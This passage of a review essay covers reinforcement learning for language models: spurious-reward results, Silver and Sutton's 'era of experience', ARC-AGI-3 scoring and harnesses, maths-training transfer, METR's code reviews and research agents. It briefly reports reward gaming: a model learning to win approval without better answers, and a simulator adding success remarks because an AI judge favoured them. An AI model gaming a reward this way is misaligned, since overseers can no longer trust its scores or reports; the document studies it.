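*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives another explanation, that the Qwen model had already seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), which summarises the evidence, the Qwen model could complete 54.6% of the test problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a clean set of problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both explanations, arguing that its own training data didn't overlap with Qwen's and that clipping mainly changes how varied the answers are.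 *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the experiments used different models, instructions and clipping.

Formatting probably explains part of the gain as well. Chen and colleagues found that base models scored higher on every test when a correct answer counted anywhere in the response, so some apparent mistakes were correct answers in the wrong place.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses the gain from coin-toss rewards as a rough measure of how much ability pretraining left unused, since a model that improves under such rewards must already have had the ability. In one experiment, the questions were strings of random tokens, and the effect of training depended heavily on whether instructions for solving a maths problem came before them. This suggests that a few words of description can bring out a skill even when the reward carries no information. The coin-toss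 results are therefore a good reason to distrust gains on old maths tests, especially with Qwen models, but they are weak evidence about tasks where the model doesn't already have the skill.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton think that training on checkable outcomes is an early stage of an "era of experience". They divide the recent history of AI into an era of simulation, when programs such as AlphaZero mastered closed problems, and an era of human data, when language models became general by imitating people. They argue that AI systems lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves between the first era and the second, and they expect the era of experience to combine that ability with the generality of language models.

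Silver and Sutton's main argument is that rewards should come from the consequences of actions rather than from experts' prejudgements. An expert's rating of a proposed cake recipe is a prejudgement, because nobody has baked the cake. A system trained on such ratings can't discover a recipe that experts underrate. A person who has eaten the cake and says it was good is reporting a consequence, which Silver and Sutton count as a grounded reward even though it comes from a human. Their distinction matches the one between critique and outcome signals fairly well, although a diner may praise a bad cake out of politeness.

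They support it with a thought experiment about the history of science. A system trained on the best human answers of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on those of 300 years ago by Newton's mechanics. Better imitation wouldn't have moved it from the first explanation to the second, because that took experiments whose results contradicted what people believed. This seems right about humanity as a whole, but it is less convincing about any one system, which could read about other people's experiments. The argument is strongest if AI systems are to make the discoveries themselves.

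Most goals don't come with a score, so Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that picks measurable signals to suit the user's request. For somebody who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps, and be adjusted over time according to the user's satisfaction. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a great deal of learning from the signals. But the user's satisfaction would still be the final measure of success, and Wen and colleagues showed that a model can learn to raise approval without giving better answers. That is at least harder to do when the user is judging the results of three months of exercise rather than a paragraph of advice.

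Karpathy accepts part of this. According to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*, in 2025 he still considered reward functions unreliable and easy to game, and thought that people learn by much more efficient methods that nobody has properly invented for machines. But he expected reinforcement learning to grow substantially, and saw promise in environments where a model can act and see the consequences. He thought the hard part would be building a large and varied enough collection of these environments.

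### Sutton's concession and what he still finds missing

By 2026, Sutton had stated his objection to language models more precisely. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* reports his view that discovery requires producing variations, evaluating them, and keeping the ones that work. He argues that ordinary generative AI produces variations but can't tell which are good, so a valuable new idea is lost as soon as it appears. He limits this criticism to models that don't evaluate their own output while they run. The systems he considers "capable of true creativity and true discovery" include AlphaGo, AlphaProof and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which can run the code it writes and see whether it works.

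This is a large concession, because Claude Code is built on a language model. A defender of language models can reply that the systems people use already have the feedback loop Sutton asks for, because developers train them on checked answers and the systems then run programs, read the errors and try again. On this view, the remaining question is how many domains allow a similar check. The Decoder notes that nobody knows how far the approach will extend beyond programming, games and other clearly testable tasks.

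Sutton's answer concerns the third step. He objects that developers train a standard network once, after which it gradually loses its capacity to learn, and he wants a system that keeps renewing itself. When Claude Code fixes a bug, the repair stays in the files, but the model's weights don't change. Unless somebody saves a note or trains a later model on the record, the system will approach the next bug without what it learned from the first. Whether that matters depends on how much a system can keep in its notes. A short lesson about a software library fits easily into a model's input, but the feel for a domain that people acquire over ten years of practice may not. AlphaZero stored what it learned from millions of games in its weights.

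The usual obstacle to updating a network's weights continually is catastrophic forgetting, in which the network overwrites old knowledge as it learns. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that this is "totally curable" with an algorithm he has worked on. But The Decoder reports that he also regards reliable continual learning as the major unmet requirement of his plan. He also told Sequoia that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

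Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence. Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto with Khurram Javed after both left Keen Technologies, a start-up with similar ambitions. The Indian Express reports that Oak Lab wants algorithms that learn in real time without storing or replaying old data. Its long-term target is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Unlike AlphaProof, which started from a hundred thousand human proofs, this agent would begin with no specialist knowledge. It would also lack the pretraining that helped R1-Zero find its first successes, so it would presumably have to learn from signals that arrive far more often than a verdict at the end of a proof.

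## From 2025: working out unstated rules by playing

A player who hasn't been told the rules of a game can look for a manual or start playing and see what happens. Programs that read manuals are older than today's language models. In *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework* (2014), Branavan and colleagues gave a program the official manual of *Civilization II*, a strategy game about building an empire. The manual has 2,083 sentences, or about 35,000 words. The program used it to play Freeciv, an open-source version of the game, and ran 500 simulated continuations at each step. The manual guided its play, but the program still needed feedback from the simulations to learn which sentences applied to its position.

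A manual can still greatly reduce the number of games needed. A win or a loss gives at most one bit of information, so if each of the manual's 2,083 sentences gave just one useful bit, it would take at least 2,083 finished games to learn as much from wins and losses alone.

Later systems relied more on the text. In Read to Fight Monsters (RTFM), a test environment from 2019, each game came with a document explaining how to beat its monsters. These facts changed between games, so a program had to read them instead of memorising them. In SPRING, from 2023, a language model read the academic paper describing the survival game Crafter, then played the game without any training on it. The model could already read English, so it didn't have to learn from play what the sentences meant.

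### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, released ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of 135 small video games, 25 of them public. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The foundation's earlier tests used still puzzles, where the player sees a few pairs of coloured grids and works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other.

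The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a square. Nothing happens until the player acts. The designers left out numbers, letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They gave the games names such as ls20 because a descriptive name might reveal the goal.

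ARC Prize tells a language model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. After each action, the model receives the new grid as text and the number of the level it is on. It never sees its score. The level number is the only sure sign of success and it rarely changes, but the grid shows the effect of every action. In principle, one grid can carry

$$64 \times 64 \times \log_2 16 = 16{,}384 \text{ bits},$$

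whereas each reward in R1-Zero's training carried at most one. Most of a grid just repeats the one before, but the feedback loop is still very tight.

The designers assume the player has some basic knowledge, for example that objects persist and can collide, that shapes can be symmetrical, that things fall, and that some objects pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes solves it (in ls20, once in 355 attempts), and later levels combine what the earlier ones introduced. To make sure the later levels couldn't be beaten by luck, the designers checked that a million random actions didn't beat any of them.

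### Scoring against people

Ten members of the public tried each game without instructions, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished. So its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they took and uses the middle one as the human baseline, $h$. If a model completes the level in $a$ actions, its score for that level is

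$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. (The paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, although 1.15 squared is about 132%.) ARC Prize stops the model once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level.

Later levels count for more. With $n$ levels, of which the model completes the first $k$, its score for the game is

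$$E = \min\left(\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + k}{1 + 2 + \dots + n},\ \frac{S_1 + 2S_2 + \dots + nS_n}{1 + 2 + \dots + n}\right),$$

where levels it didn't complete score zero. If a model finishes the first three of five levels with twice the human number of actions, it gets $6 \times 0.25 / 15 = 10\%$. The limit on the left keeps it from making up for unfinished levels by being very quick on the early ones.

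Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time without losing points. The score therefore measures how much experience the model needs rather than how much computation it uses.

An earlier version of the test made it easier to succeed by trying everything. A preview competition in 2025 scored programs mainly on how many levels they completed. According to *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025), the limits allowed up to 96,000 actions in a single game. The winner, which scored 12.58%, used a small neural network that learned which actions would change the picture. The runner-up built a map of the game states it had seen. *ARC-AGI-3* describes both as exploring as widely as possible to find a winning combination. People need about 50 actions for one of the longer public levels, so searches like these would now score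 very little.

### Painting from a pattern

One public game, cd82, has a container, some paint and a target picture in the top-left corner. A player could work out the rules roughly as follows:

1. She tries the keys and sees that the third one turns the container.
2. She presses the fifth key, and the container dips into the paint.
3. She turns the container, dips it again and sees the paint land on a different side. The direction of the container must decide which side changes colour.
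4. She notices the picture in the corner and guesses that she has to copy it.
5. She turns and dips until the colours match. The level number goes up, which supports her guess.

She learns how the game responds from the first three steps, but not what counts as winning. She can only guess the goal from the picture, and she finds out whether she is right when the level ends.

*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in May 2026, reviewed 160 attempts by these two leading models. In cd82, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had noticed by its fourth action that the third key turned the container, and by its sixth it had seen the paint. It never combined the two facts into a plan, and it scored 0%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 misread the same game as one about sand or filling areas with colour, and mistook ls20 for Breakout, the game of bouncing a ball at bricks. Both models often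 explained unfamiliar games as versions of familiar ones. The example of environments $A$ and $B$ showed this same risk of starting with a strong belief about which game one is in.

A player can win a level while misunderstanding the rules. In another game, ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to match shapes and push things, but it kept clicking on the targets and never recovered. The first win was accurate feedback, but it was consistent with both the real rule and the mistaken one. To tell them apart, the model needed to try an action that would have different results under the two rules.

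### From 0.5% to 99.9%

The scores below are for the 55 games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models and doesn't publish:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

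The March figure comes from the April revision of the paper. It was the best score at release, but it is very low. In a game with five levels, finishing the first level as efficiently as the human baseline earns 1/15, or 6.7%. A model could average 0.5% by doing that in one game out of 13 and failing completely in the rest.

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model also completed five public games that no model had beaten before. According to The Decoder, it solved four of these at or above human level and sometimes translated a game into equations, for example to describe reflections. ARC Prize put Anthropic's separate "Fable-class" models at around 20%.

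A harness is the software that passes the grids to a model and the model's actions back to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes in its replies. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI complained that this discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to interpret the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters, which is enough for about 42 grids at one character per square.

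OpenAI ran the model again with its own settings, which kept the model's private reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. It finished all six levels of one public game, although no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so the model was still behind the average tester even with its memory.

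The Provider Adapter harness gives a model this kind of memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports Astra's results at six reasoning settings. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, including the one with no private reasoning. With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% with no private reasoning, 17.5% at the "low" setting and 62.7% at the maximum. Astra may do better with no private reasoning than with a little because it has to reason in its replies instead, which the Standard harness keeps.

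ARC Prize treats the Standard harness as the like-for-like test because it gives every company's model the same simple interface, without any company's special features. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to cope with those conditions. The Decoder reported that when OpenAI published its July results, ARC Prize said it left such settings out to keep comparisons fair. Many news reports still compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and admits that TNW, a technology news site, had made the same comparison. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement in a few months.

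The adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with a person, though. ARC Prize's human testers had no notepad, but they could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected models to explore more than people even in games they solved, but it now says that models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules. So Astra's score of 62.7% probably reflects levels it failed more than levels it solved slowly.

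Astra costs much more than human testers. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while the testers cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

### Learning while the weights stay fixed

Astra's weights stay the same while it plays, so what it learns about a game is kept in its input (in-context learning). In one game, its notes included "rotate=(49,18)", which records where to click to turn something. In another, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to keep track of where it was and what it was carrying. These notes amount to a small world model written as text, which anyone can read without training a probe, as they would have to for the board inside Othello-GPT.

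ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run code. For a maze game called tu93, Astra wrote a program to find routes, added rules for combat, and then modelled the moving guards. Another program kept checking its predictions against what happened in the game. Astra therefore built its own simulator from what it saw, whereas AlphaZero's programmers supplied one. MuZero also learned a model of each game, but it started with random weights and had to store everything it learned in them.

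Astra still needs feedback while it plays. If the harness stopped returning the grids, Astra could not find out what the third key does, however long it reasoned. These results are therefore consistent with the claim that task information has to come from somewhere, but they count against the stronger claim that a system must train on a game before it can play it well. A system trained on other things can find out the rules of a new game within a few dozen actions.

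A model can play well using what another model learned by exploring. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) describes an agent built on GPT-5.6 that completed all 183 levels of the public games with a score of 100%. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.4% using manuals that the GPT-5.6 agent had written. This resembles the *Civilization* experiment, except that a model worked out the rules and wrote the manual itself. It also partly answers Sutton's complaint that a model with fixed weights keeps nothing from its experience, since the manuals remain after the run and other models can use them.

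The score calls for some caution because Bedi was promoting a product and public games are a weak test of learning. To show this weakness, ARC Prize has released software that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A manual may also contain solutions along with the rules, and copying a list of moves teaches a reader very little about the game.

### The New York University argument

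By May 2026 Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University (NYU), and his colleagues had argued that AI still struggles with games it has never seen. NYU's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* summarises their evidence about three kinds of system. Reinforcement learning can produce superhuman players, but only after millions or billions of games, and a small change to the colours or positions on the screen can ruin their performance. Programs that plan ahead are more general but need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games, and when they succeed at famous ones, they often rely on software that people wrote for that game.

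Togelius and colleagues suspect that the cause is the training data, which is mostly text rather than sequences of game states and actions. They propose that a system should be able to learn a new game in about the time a skilled person needs, perhaps tens of hours, without earlier exposure to the game or huge amounts of simulation. They consider programming an exception because it resembles a game with clear rules and immediate feedback, and developers have trained models on it extensively.

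Results from ARC-AGI-3 in spring 2026 supported this view. The best models scored below 1%, and specially written software, called a harness, made a large difference on some games and none on others. Researchers at Duke University developed one harness on three public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score on a variant of a fourth game, tr87, from 0% to 97.1%, but the model scored 0% on bp35 with or without it. The harness contained a human-supplied strategy that was good for only some games.

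The claim by Togelius and colleagues that language models play unfamiliar games badly was fair when they made it, but it no longer holds for short, turn-based puzzle games. Astra scored 62.7% on unpublished games through a simple interface that contained no strategy for any of them. Even the Provider Adapter only improves Astra's memory.

Their own standard is harder to meet. ARC Prize designed its games so that people could finish them within about 20 minutes. The games wait for the player, involve no chance and have a definite end. ARC Prize says the games don't represent the complexity of the real world and that Astra's score doesn't make it an AGI. A commercial video game may take 50 hours and demand quick reactions, and the results of a bad decision may not show until much later. Notes that work for a few hundred actions might not be enough for a game like that.

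Commercial games provide some evidence. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol has beaten *Pokémon FireRed* and completed a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. But neither game is a clean test of learning from scratch, because players have written an enormous amount about Pokémon, and a sequel shares a good deal with the original. A better test would use a long game that its studio had kept secret and that had no famous predecessor, and would give the model and skilled human players the same number of hours.

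### Practice on similar puzzles

Togelius and colleagues attributed the poor scores to a lack of training on game states and actions. Their explanation also suggests how developers could have raised the scores. A company could generate thousands of small grid games and train a model to win them. The private games would then be more familiar to the model than they are supposed to be.

ARC Prize thinks something like this happened with its earlier puzzles, whether or not the companies intended it. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a verifier and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of puzzles, a supposedly new one will closely resemble something in the training data. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called the number 3 green and 6 magenta while solving a puzzle. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but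 the instructions didn't mention ARC or specify which colour each number stood for.

For the new test, ARC Prize made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them. It also checked pairs of games for similarity by writing programs to solve them. If one program could solve both games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too alike. These precautions make it hard to prepare for the private games by studying the public ones. They are less useful against a developer that trains on a very wide range of invented games, since some of those may use the same ideas as the private games.

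The change of harness is one reason to doubt that practice on similar puzzles fully explains the results. The same version of GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games when it could keep its reasoning, and Astra gained 37 points on the private games. In both cases any practice was already in the weights, so much of the earlier failure came from poor memory during play. This doesn't show where the models learned to explore so well. ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead to stronger logical reasoning, which could come from training on mathematics and programming. Its habit of writing equations fits that explanation, but a model could also learn to do this by practising on grid games.

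Even if practice on similar games explains most of the gains, Astra had no information about the rules of a particular private game until it started to play, and it worked them out in fewer actions than most people who finished. The case for generality would be weaker, though, because the skill might cover only short puzzles on coloured grids. It would also mean that the model had learned from a tight feedback loop during training how to learn from one during use. One could test whether the skill extends beyond such puzzles by giving Astra equally unfamiliar rules in a different form, such as an invented card game against opponents or a simulated machine with unlabelled controls, and seeing how many more actions it needed.

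## From 2025: fields where checks are slow, costly or missing

The games in ARC-AGI-3 can be restarted with a key press and give a clear sign of success. Most paid work is harder to repeat and check. A company can launch a particular product only once, and it may take two years to find out whether the launch was a good idea. Whether language models can become competent at such work depends a great deal on how much of the ability they gain from checkable tasks carries over.

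### A thousand attempts at one task

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in June 2026 that a task has to be "grindable" as well as easy to check for models to improve at it quickly. By this he means that developers can run many attempts in parallel, in a simulator that they can reset to exactly the same state each time. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he uses this to explain why models have improved more slowly at using ordinary websites and apps than at programming, although it is easy to see whether the right item has been ordered or the tax return filed. A thousand agents can each work on a copy of the same software project with the same missing feature, but they can't all practise on Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would notice and block them.

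Developers can build imitations of Gmail or Slack for models to practise on, but this currently takes a lot of labour. Patel expects rapid progress in computer use once models can write good imitations themselves. He also mentions other reasons for the slow progress, such as a shortage of good visual material in pretraining, so computer use isn't a clean test of his idea.

Repetition matters because a single result says little about which decision caused it. Suppose a pricing policy raises a new shop's chance of surviving its first year from 50% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% level of significance, a researcher would need about

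$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 0.4)}{(0.6 - 0.5)^2} \approx 385$$

shops with each policy. If a shop were a program, a developer could run all 770 attempts in an afternoon and then test the next policy.

People open successful shops without 770 attempts because they learn much more from each one. An owner sees which shelves empty first and hears what customers complain about. Patel thinks models lack this in training, and he roughly estimates that they are a millionth as efficient as people at learning from examples. Building a business, winning court cases and running an election campaign all require acting in the world, and the results may take years.

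According to Patel, the AI companies are betting that this won't matter. If a model practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, it may acquire general skills, such as making progress for weeks despite errors and ambiguity. It could then learn the specifics of a new job from its input. Inefficient training would be tolerable, since a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 fit this expectation fairly well.

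Patel doubts that the bet extends to advising Lyndon Johnson on how to win a Senate seat in 1948. He cites, as a hint, a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that models may get worse on inputs longer than those they trained on. Patel asks why office tasks would prepare a model to build a company if practice on short inputs doesn't prepare it for long ones. He admits he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, but he is right that the question is empirical.

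### What practice in maths does elsewhere

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how much training on maths, where answers can be checked, improves models at other tasks. It compared more than 20 reasoning models and found that many that had improved at maths had not improved elsewhere. Gains carried over more in models trained by reinforcement learning than in those trained to imitate worked solutions.

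Those models differed in many other ways, so Huan and colleagues also trained two copies of one base model, with 14 billion weights, on the same maths problems. One copy imitated a stronger model's solutions, and the other practised by reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers. Each row of the table averages four tests:

| Tests | Base model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
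|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Science, programming, planning and medicine | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Conversation, common sense, instructions and factual accuracy | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

(For reinforcement learning, the paper prints an average of 60.0% in the second row, but the four scores it lists average 51.0%.)

To express transfer as one number, they take the relative gain on each test, average it over a group of tests, and divide by the average relative gain in maths:

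$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{mean of } (R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}})/R_{\text{before}} \text{ on the other tests}}{\text{mean of } (R_{\text{after}} - R_{\text{before}})/R_{\text{before}} \text{ on the maths tests}}.$$

Reinforcement learning scored 79.6 on the second group of tests and 29.3 on the third. These scores overstate how broadly the gains transferred, because relative gains are very large when the starting score is tiny. On the planning test, the model went from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without that test, the 79.6 would be about 15. The 29.3 depends just as heavily on a conversation test where the model went from 10.0% to 28.2%, and would be about 5 without it. The base model may have done so badly on these two tests partly because it hadn't learned to answer in the expected form, a problem that also inflated some of the gains from reinforcement learning in maths.

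Accuracy rose by 15 points on graduate-level science and 11 on programming, but by less than 3 on medical questions, which probably depend more on knowing facts. Practising maths seems to help a model with other problems that take several steps of reasoning. But all twelve tests have answers that can be marked right or wrong, so the study can't show whether the benefit extends to work without such answers.

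The copy that imitated solutions got much worse at ordinary tasks. On one test of factual accuracy it fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, perhaps because it had stopped answering in a usable form. Its internal representations and word choices had also moved further from the base model's than the other copy's had. So the imitation that widened the range of solvable problems in Yue and colleagues' study may also make a model considerably worse at other tasks.

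### The same code, tested and reviewed

Software is a good place to look for a gap between what a program can check and what people want, because the same code can be tested automatically and reviewed by a person. METR, which measures AI capabilities, has made this comparison twice.

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed all of the original programmer's tests in 38% of attempts. METR then read 15 submissions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready for use. Those four needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work each, about a third of the time the tasks had taken people. None of the four included adequate tests of its own, and three had incomplete documentation.

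METR's staff made those judgements themselves, but for *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that counts a change as correct if it passes the project's tests. To measure how strict the maintainers were, METR also had them review 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they accepted only 68% of the human-written ones.

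METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would have been rejected. The automatic scores also seemed to be rising faster, but that difference largely disappeared when METR looked only at models that were the best of their time.

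Here a maintainer's verdict, which is critique, is noisier than a test result, which is an outcome signal, but it contains information about the task that the tests leave out. A maintainer knows the project's coding style and that somebody will have to understand the code in five years. The tests only cover what the code does, and they cover that incompletely, since some of the rejected changes didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

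METR suggested in 2025 that training on automatic scores might explain the gap, because models get better at whatever the scores measure. The gap may also exist because the models had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a change after the first review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, in which case a page describing the project's standards might help as much as further training.

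The gap may also have narrowed since METR's comparison, whose newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that many of the company's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026. Their employer sells the model, but they also have to work with the code.

### Research with a score

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The speedup depends on how inefficient the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it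 as a gain in real training.

Claude has also done well on a longer project with a score. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents Burns and colleagues' problem of weak models supervising stronger ones, and scored them on the share of the performance gap they recovered. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents proposed and ran their own experiments and recovered 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

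Despite models' skill at experiments, Anthropic concluded in a July 2026 system card (a safety report on a new model) that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its research scientists and engineers. It also found that the model didn't cross the company's threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress.

The two findings are compatible even if Claude does every part of the work equally well. By Amdahl's law, if a share $f$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest doesn't change, the whole becomes

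$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

times as fast. With $f = 0.5$ and $s = 52$, this is 1.96. Making half of the work 52 times as fast therefore doesn't quite double the overall speed, and with $f = 0.9$ the result is still only 8.5. Anthropic reports that people's review of code has already become a bottleneck. The contrast between 52-fold and no dramatic acceleration is therefore weak evidence about what models can do without a score, since people may simply be slow at checking what the models produce.

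Anthropic tested the models' judgement more directly. It took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful direction, showed models the session up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. The best model won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. On these crude figures, the best model would choose better than researchers overall only if they chose badly more than two-thirds of the time.

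There is some evidence that models are improving at vaguer work too. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended programming tasks, 50 percentage points more than six months earlier. Another Claude judged the results, so it's hard to know how much of the improvement the engineers would have noticed.

### Research without one

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on research that no program scores. They gave it the central questions of two papers that weren't yet public, and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade what it wrote. One paper was about controlling the personality traits of language models. The other was about detecting when new data differs from what a model for analysing tables has seen. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running models,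 and separate funds for experiments.

The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. The researchers' collaborators had predicted worse, with nine of the eleven who answered the question expecting the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

The agents did badly at deciding what to try and when to give up. The one working on personality traits planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both rejected their most ambitious ideas after tests on small amounts of data, some of it synthetic. One reviewer objected that one agent had concluded that no useful signal existed after only a few had failed. Both agents spent less than half of their budgets for running models.

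The agents had plenty of feedback. Each could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of itself that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds, this copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed to start again with a different method. The reviews were long lists that mixed serious objections with trivial ones, and the agents seemed to give both similar weight.

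Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable judge of research could be used as a reward, which might lead to quick progress. They can't tell whether they have found one, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Human reviewers aren't very reliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

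Kirgis and colleagues' study differed from Anthropic's successes in more than the missing score. Its agents had to keep track of a plan for six days, which is a long time for an agent. Anthropic's agents worked in parallel, shared their findings and used far more money. Both of Kirgis and colleagues' agents also exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, a rule that any program could check. Vague goals don't explain that failure, which suggests that the agents lost track of their instructions as the work went on.

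The study is also small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions reproduced nearly all the same failures, so Claude's weaknesses can't fully explain them. Neither Opus 5 nor Astra was tested, and given the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores between spring and autumn, they may not fail in the same way.

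### Simulators that learn

When agents can't practise on the real thing, developers can train a second model to imitate it. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, describes a language model from Alibaba that plays the part of a computer system. An agent types a command, and the model writes what the system would have displayed:

$$\hat{o}_{t+1} = f_\theta(c,\ o_{\le t},\ a_{\le t}).$$

Here $c$ describes the system and its starting state, $o_{\le t}$ is everything the system has displayed so far, and $a_{\le t}$ is everything the agent has done, including the latest action. Unlike MuZero's learned model, Qwen-AgentWorld predicts readable text, such as an error message or a description of a phone's screen. It covers seven kinds of environment: command-line terminals, software projects, web search, external tools, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers.

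The team drew on more than ten million recorded sessions with real systems, and trained the model in three stages:

1. The model continued its pretraining on recorded sessions, along with texts about fields such as law and medicine. The training program mostly ignored responses that just repeated the agent's action, since they contain little to learn.
2. It imitated 7,094 examples in which another model reasoned about what an action would do before predicting the response.
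3. It practised by reinforcement learning. An AI judge scored its predictions on five criteria, including factual accuracy and consistency with earlier turns. For some predictions, a program also checked whether the response was right.

In the third stage, the model learned to include remarks in its predictions about how successful the operation had been, because the judge scored those predictions higher. The team dealt with this by using the program's checks and giving the judge stricter instructions.

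The larger version scored 58.7 out of 100 on a test that compared its predictions with the responses of real systems, up from 54.7 before the training. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. No model scored above 38 on web search, where predicting the results requires knowing what is on the web that day.

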